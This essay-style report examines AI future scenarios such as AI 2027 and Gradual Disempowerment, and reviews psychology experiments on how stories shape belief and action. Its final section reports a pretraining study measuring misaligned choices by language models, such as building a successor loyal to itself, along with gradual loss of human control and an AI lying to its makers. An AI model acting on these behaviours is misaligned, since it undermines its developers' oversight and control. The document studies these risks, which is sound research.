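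Suppose that each year the people in an organisation hand AI the final say over a tenth of the decisions they still make. They would make 90 percent of the decisions after one year, 35 percent after ten years (0.9¹⁰) and 12 percent after twenty. The yearly loss starts at ten percentage points and then shrinks, so no single year looks decisive. A sceptic could reply that people would hand over the trivial decisions first, and that the last 12 percent might include everything important.

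Another objection is that people would keep their votes, shares and property, and if AI really does what they ask, they could ask it to help them stop the drift. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that advice doesn't change incentives. A company's AI can warn its owner that replacing staff is bad for society, and the owner may agree but be unable to afford to stop unless competitors do too. This answer is reasonable where competition is fierce but weaker for governments, which can change the rules for every company at once.

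In the British office's Transformation Economy scenario, AI mostly does as it is told, and people still approve the big strategic decisions. But they overrule AI less and less, and the outlook to 2040 is that people will probably become more disempowered even if the systems stay secure. This shows that the officials and their reviewers found such gradual disempowerment plausible, but it is not evidence that the process has started.

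*Gradual Disempowerment* is the clearest case for Freedman's warning. Readers of *AI 2027* learn to watch for events such as a committee vote or an AI lying to its makers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could watch for such events for decades while losing control through a series of steps that each seemed sensible.

Impersonal accounts can give too little weight to individual decisions. No theory of gradual diffusion or shifting incentives would have predicted that the US government would cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest model in June 2026. A handful of people run the few AI companies, so individual decisions may matter more in AI than they did in the spread of electricity.

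### Does every account make the future look fixed?

Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three manifestos that tell rival stories about AI. MIRI fears extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants to speed technology up, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities. The paper argues that each manifesto presents the future as "both inevitable and predetermined" unless people adopt its remedy, and that this narrows what governments consider.

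Part of this charge is unfair. A doctor who warns that an infection will be fatal without treatment is not claiming that the patient's future is fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev's criticism of the remedies is stronger, because each manifesto allows only one. But manifestos are meant to make a choice look stark, so three of them are a poor sample of what people say about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

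The charge still applies in part to the British scenarios. They offer five futures, and the office says the real one will mix them, but in all five AI improves and more people use it. None describes a country that largely refuses AI, although DAIR would consider that a legitimate choice. The scenarios also leave out British policy, which can make Britain look like a spectator, even though the office wants the opposite. CFG's scenarios also allow different paths but limit the possible outcomes, and CFG is blunter about this, telling its readers that "there is no business-as-usual scenario".

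Narayanan and Kapoor make the same accusation against their opponents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle "technological determinism". Their own claim that human institutions set the pace is also a firm prediction, though it leaves people more to do. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal", which can suggest that AI is bound to become part of ordinary life and that the only question is how to adjust.

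*Gradual Disempowerment* is the most exposed to the charge, because if nobody is driving the process, it is not obvious who could stop it. Kulveit and colleagues do propose responses, such as measuring how much influence people still have over the economy and politics, and limiting how much AI can gain. They offer more remedies than Oldenburg and Papyshev found in the manifestos, but they do not present any of them as easy.

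### Who acts on an account without a plot?

*AI as Normal Technology* has found an audience. Narayanan and Kapoor called it the most influential thing either of them had done, and The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (October 2026) introduced it as "extremely influential". A reviewer for the law site Jotwell thought the title could become a catchphrase for "disaffected legal scholars and policy wonks". Such people write rules, advise agencies and run audits, so they can act on the essay through their jobs, without a march or a petition.

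But popularity is weak evidence of action. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the reply's author admits to feeling the same way. A reader who finds the essay comforting may do nothing, while one who takes it seriously would start preparing for cyberattacks and job losses. The new research group is a definite result of the essay, but its founders include the essay's authors.

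The scenario sets reach a still narrower group. Officials from more than a dozen British departments and agencies took part in the workshops for the 2026 set, and they can change policy if the exercise persuades them. The wider public may respond mostly to the dangers even when the scenarios have no plot. In a study that the office acknowledges was small and hurried, members of the public found the risks in its first scenarios easy to imagine and the opportunities hard to grasp.

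Accounts like these therefore seem to attract different people than scenario stories do, and probably fewer outside government and universities, but nobody has measured this. *Gradual Disempowerment* has the hardest task in rallying people because it attributes the danger to incentives, which are difficult to protest against. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, can tell people to oppose building superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders can blame "Big Tech oligarchs".

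Climate change suggests that an account of an impersonal process can gain a large following. Its causes are about as impersonal as any, yet it has brought millions of people onto the streets. Campaigners helped by adding much of what a plot normally provides, including oil companies to blame, a teenage activist to follow and a temperature limit that the world must not cross. Kulveit's argument could probably gain a larger following in the same way, but its supporters would have to choose a culprit for a process that they say can happen without one.

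## What experiments show about stories, belief and action

Most of the evidence about the influence of AI scenarios comes from timing, testimony and reader numbers. Randomised experiments can give firmer answers, but there appears to have been no large experiment with *AI 2027* or the other published scenarios. Psychologists have, however, spent decades testing scenario writers' assumption that a story can make a future seem more likely, change readers' views and lead them to act.

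Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 58 percent of it.

### How detail makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

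The longer story cannot be more likely, because relations break whenever it comes true and could also break for some other reason. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent.

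The error depends partly on whether one event seems to explain the other. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In a second group, where the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., only 29 percent made the mistake. Adding a motive has a similar effect. When students read about a smuggler, 23 percent ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the researchers added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 percent did.

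Scenario writers often supply causes and motives. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 explains why America attacks DeepCent, and DeepCent's progress explains why the committee might vote to continue. Each extra step lowers the probability that the whole chain happens, but a good explanation can make the story feel more likely.

The Istanbul result has another possible explanation. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted himself. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a break that the others had not considered, in which case the others had guessed too low. A scenario writer could similarly claim to be correcting a failure of imagination. This defence doesn't work for the Mr. F. result, because those students saw both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is possible,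 but they consider scenarios highly misleading when used as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely without showing a new way it could happen. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate they had imagined a better chance. Everyone already knew that either man could win, so they had learned nothing new about the race. But an election with two familiar candidates is much easier to picture than superintelligence, and it is unclear how well the result applies to a future without precedent.

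The wording of the question also matters. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that the conjunction fallacy can disappear when people think in frequencies. For example, a researcher can ask how many of 100 men have had heart attacks, and how many of those are also over 55. Readers of a scenario could try this by imagining 100 possible futures, but they would have no survey data on how many contain an AI takeover.

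Tversky and Kahneman warn that people find it easier to believe a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps than to believe it will fail, even when the two are equally probable, because failure can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. This warning applies to policy proposals such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a success story of this kind even though its authors thought the deal might well collapse.

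### Absorption in a story

Belief also depends on how absorbed readers become in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a young girl at a shopping mall. They measured how absorbed readers became, which they called "transportation". Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with the views the story implied, for example about how safe shopping malls are. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

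If the result about labels holds more widely, disclaimers do little to stop readers from believing a story. Citrini, Yudkowsky and Soares all denied that their stories were predictions, but an absorbed reader may still believe them. The link between absorption and belief is harder to interpret, because people who already agree with a story may become absorbed in it more easily.

According to the theory, absorbed readers don't notice that someone is trying to persuade them, so they don't argue back. Oschatz and Marker (2020) tested this in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* by combining 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-story message, such as a brochure. Stories were more persuasive, but only by 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.16 at follow-ups between one day and six months later. Absorption accounted for less than a tenth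 of the immediate advantage and no detectable part of the later one. Only some of the experiments measured absorption, so more data might still support the theory.

Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis found that stories had an advantage in changing attitudes and intentions, but no clear advantage in changing beliefs about what is true. Another meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more influence on intentions. These findings are awkward for a forecast written as a story, because a forecast is meant to inform beliefs, and they may be a reason to publish numerical forecasts alongside the plot, as the *AI 2027* team did. However, nearly all the experiments in Oschatz and Marker's analysis concerned health, and beliefs about AI in 2030 may not change in the same way as beliefs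 about cancer screening.

### Better than nothing, or better than an essay?

Stories look more powerful when researchers compare them with no message. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations of 0.17 with beliefs, 0.19 with attitudes and 0.17 with intentions, equivalent to 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation with behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies with 978 people.

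*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of 77 experiments with 24,380 people, all using film, television, radio or podcasts. The table compares people who received a story with people who received nothing or something unrelated.

| Outcome | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 |
| Intentions | 0.30 |
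| Attitudes | 0.28 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 |
| How important an issue seems | 0.16 (could be zero) |
| What people think others do or approve of | 0.06 (could be zero) |

The average person who received a story therefore ended up more favourable to its message than about 61 percent of those who didn't. But when Rahmani and colleagues compared stories with other messages containing the same information, they found no clear difference. They suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract and hold a large audience.

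That would fit the popularity of George Chesney's invasion story, which reached people who would never have read a specialist work on defence. Experiments cannot measure this advantage, because participants agree to read whatever the researchers give them.

Two findings should lower expectations for written scenarios. First, effects averaged 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.28 online, but only 0.11 in the field, where people hear a story in more ordinary conditions, and the field result was too uncertain to rule out zero. Second, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 people, found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker found the opposite pattern, with an advantage of 0.23 for print and 0.08 for audio and video, although this difference could easily be due to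 chance. It is still unclear whether a scenario would persuade more people as a film than in print.

### From imagining to acting

The best-known evidence that imagining something leads to action comes from a study of cable television by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982). Before cable service arrived, researchers visited homes in Arizona. They told some residents about its benefits, and asked others to imagine enjoying the same benefits. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 47 percent of those who had imagined using the service signed up, compared with about 20 percent of those who had only heard about it.

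This was a real purchase, which is better evidence than a questionnaire answer. But the residents imagined something pleasant for themselves, and a salesperson then offered them a simple way to get it. In Freedman's terms, they had a clear first move. Investors who read Citrini's memo also had one, but most readers of *AI 2027* did not.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would support policies more strongly after imagining a danger in their own lives. They built an AI system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story about themselves in a possible future. In the first of two experiments, which had 1,007 American participants, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, which had 894 participants, one group wrote about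 a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared each group with people who read a ready-made story on the same issue and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated.

| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Danger feels closer, compared with a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Danger feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
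| Support for policy, compared with a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be zero) | 0.67 |

Making a danger feel closer was therefore much more reliable than changing what people wanted governments to do about it. The effects on views about science funding came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. Among those who knew more, the effect on policy views was close to zero.

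Published scenarios are the same for every reader, so the results for the ready-made stories are more relevant to them. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of how these stories compared with unrelated writing. They made the danger feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding (0.80 − 0.36) and 0.52 for satellites (0.90 − 0.38). They changed support for policy by about −0.06 (0.10 − 0.16) and 0.13 (0.67 − 0.54), respectively. The satellite story was a scenario from a NATO workshop. A scenario can apparently make a danger feel much closer while barely changing policy views, as *The Day After* seems to have done.

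### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI itself have mostly used short texts rather than stories. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes one in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that AI might replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. Overall, the warnings raised concern about unemployment, but earlier dates did not generally raise it further, and none of the warnings increased support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* puts the fieldwork in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than three years away.

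Scenario writers have argued at length about their dates. If the result holds for their readers, the choice between 2027 and 2030 makes little difference to what the public wants governments to do. The date may matter more to someone choosing a career or an investment.

Some critics fear that stories of human extinction distract people from harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

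Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. In every group, respondents thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

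This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people worry less about other problems. It is much weaker evidence about competition for research money, newspaper space or time in Congress, where giving more to one problem can leave less for another.

Advocates also want to know which warnings lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The decision to cover jobs and privacy in MIRI's news service therefore seems sensible, although MIRI's main demand still depends on existential risk.

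A real incident may also work better than a warning from an expert. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which a research firm tested messages in the summer of 2026. The messages in the first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of what it called the Hugging Face incident, and reported a sizable persuasive effect. But the firm had also rewritten its messages between rounds, and participants in the second round may have seen more news about AI, so the new story may not explain the whole effect. Bernie Sanders made a similar choice when he told a true story about OpenAI's agents instead of the story about Sable.

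### Trials with AI scenarios

The closest thing to a trial of an AI scenario is a very small experiment. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports on 42 people recruited from an online channel for readers of LessWrong. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. Imagining the crisis may have raised the estimates, which would be the reverse of what critics of the race narrative expect. But with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, and few stories have an effect even half that size.

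Other studies had more people but no control group. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 52 percent of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. They may have said this partly because they thought the researcher expected it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median attendee put the existential risk from advanced AI at 70 percent. The 89 people who completed the surveys before and after the event had chosen to attend, so they can't represent the public.

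A proper trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some people *AI 2027*, give others an essay with the same claims but no plot, and question everyone again a month later. If the story's advantage were 0.14 standard deviations, they would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Most people might not finish such a long scenario, which would also be useful to know.

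### Officials, investors and coalitions

Students and online volunteers differ from the people most scenario writers want to reach. Researchers have rarely studied how officials think about AI, let alone how stories affect them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials that asked about uses such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

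Expertise may not protect officials from the conjunction fallacy, since professional forecasters in Istanbul showed the same pattern as students. But officials who know a subject well may be harder to persuade, as the people familiar with science funding were. They also have colleagues who can point out a weak step in a story before they act on it. An average effect is a poor guide to how one powerful reader will respond, as Ronald Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* suggests.

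Having money at stake may not make investors more careful. Tversky and Kahneman offered some students $25 if a sequence they had chosen came up in rolls of a die. The best option was a shorter sequence contained in a longer one, because it came up whenever the longer one did. Yet 65 percent of those playing for money chose the longer one, compared with 62 percent of those playing for nothing. Unlike in this experiment, an investor in a financial market who notices other people's mistake can profit by betting against them. The experiments therefore make it plausible that Citrini's memo misled some investors, but cannot show that it moved prices.

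The evidence is weakest for coalitions. People often join a campaign because they expect others to join, but the eight studies of such perceptions in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis found almost no effect from stories. Only four studies measured whether a story made an issue seem more important. An open letter with thousands of signatures addresses people's expectations about others more directly, since it shows each new reader how many have already signed.

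### AI models as readers

Unlike Chesney's story, AI scenarios have an audience that includes language models. Before companies train these models to act as assistants, the models learn from an enormous amount of text in a stage called pretraining. If that text is full of treacherous AIs, models may learn to behave like them. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

To test the idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same kind of text with most of the material about AI removed, which meant replacing about 9 percent of the documents. The last two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model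 and well for the other. The invented documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

Tice and colleagues then gave each model more than 4,000 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They drew some of the situations from *AI 2027*. For example, Agent-4's plan to make its successor loyal to itself became a question about whether the model would design a successor to serve its developers' goals or its own. The questions were split into two sets, and the invented documents covered the situations in only one of them.

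| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect extended to situations the documents had not covered. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned actions from 45 to 51 percent on the first set and had no effect on the second. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so this increase may mean only that the model lost a slight preference for behaving well. The drop after the researchers removed text about AI is better evidence that existing writing does some harm.

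One scenario is very unlikely to have an effect like this. The researchers added about 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of each kind of document during pretraining. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about as much text as 190,000 stories the length of *Europe 2031*. The concern is the whole body of writing on dangerous AI, to which each scenario adds a little.

Tice and colleagues next trained all four models to act as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

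Adding better examples did more good than removing bad ones, so authors have little reason to stop writing warnings for fear of corrupting AI. Many of the added examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, which is close to a plot. But the researchers mixed stories with papers and news reports, so the results don't show whether the narrative form helped.

The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they chose between two written answers instead of carrying out real tasks. The researchers trained each version only once, and companies now use more intensive methods to turn a model into an assistant. The approach would at least be easy to try on a larger model, because adding the good examples in only the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit, and average scores on tests of general ability fell by only two to four percentage points.
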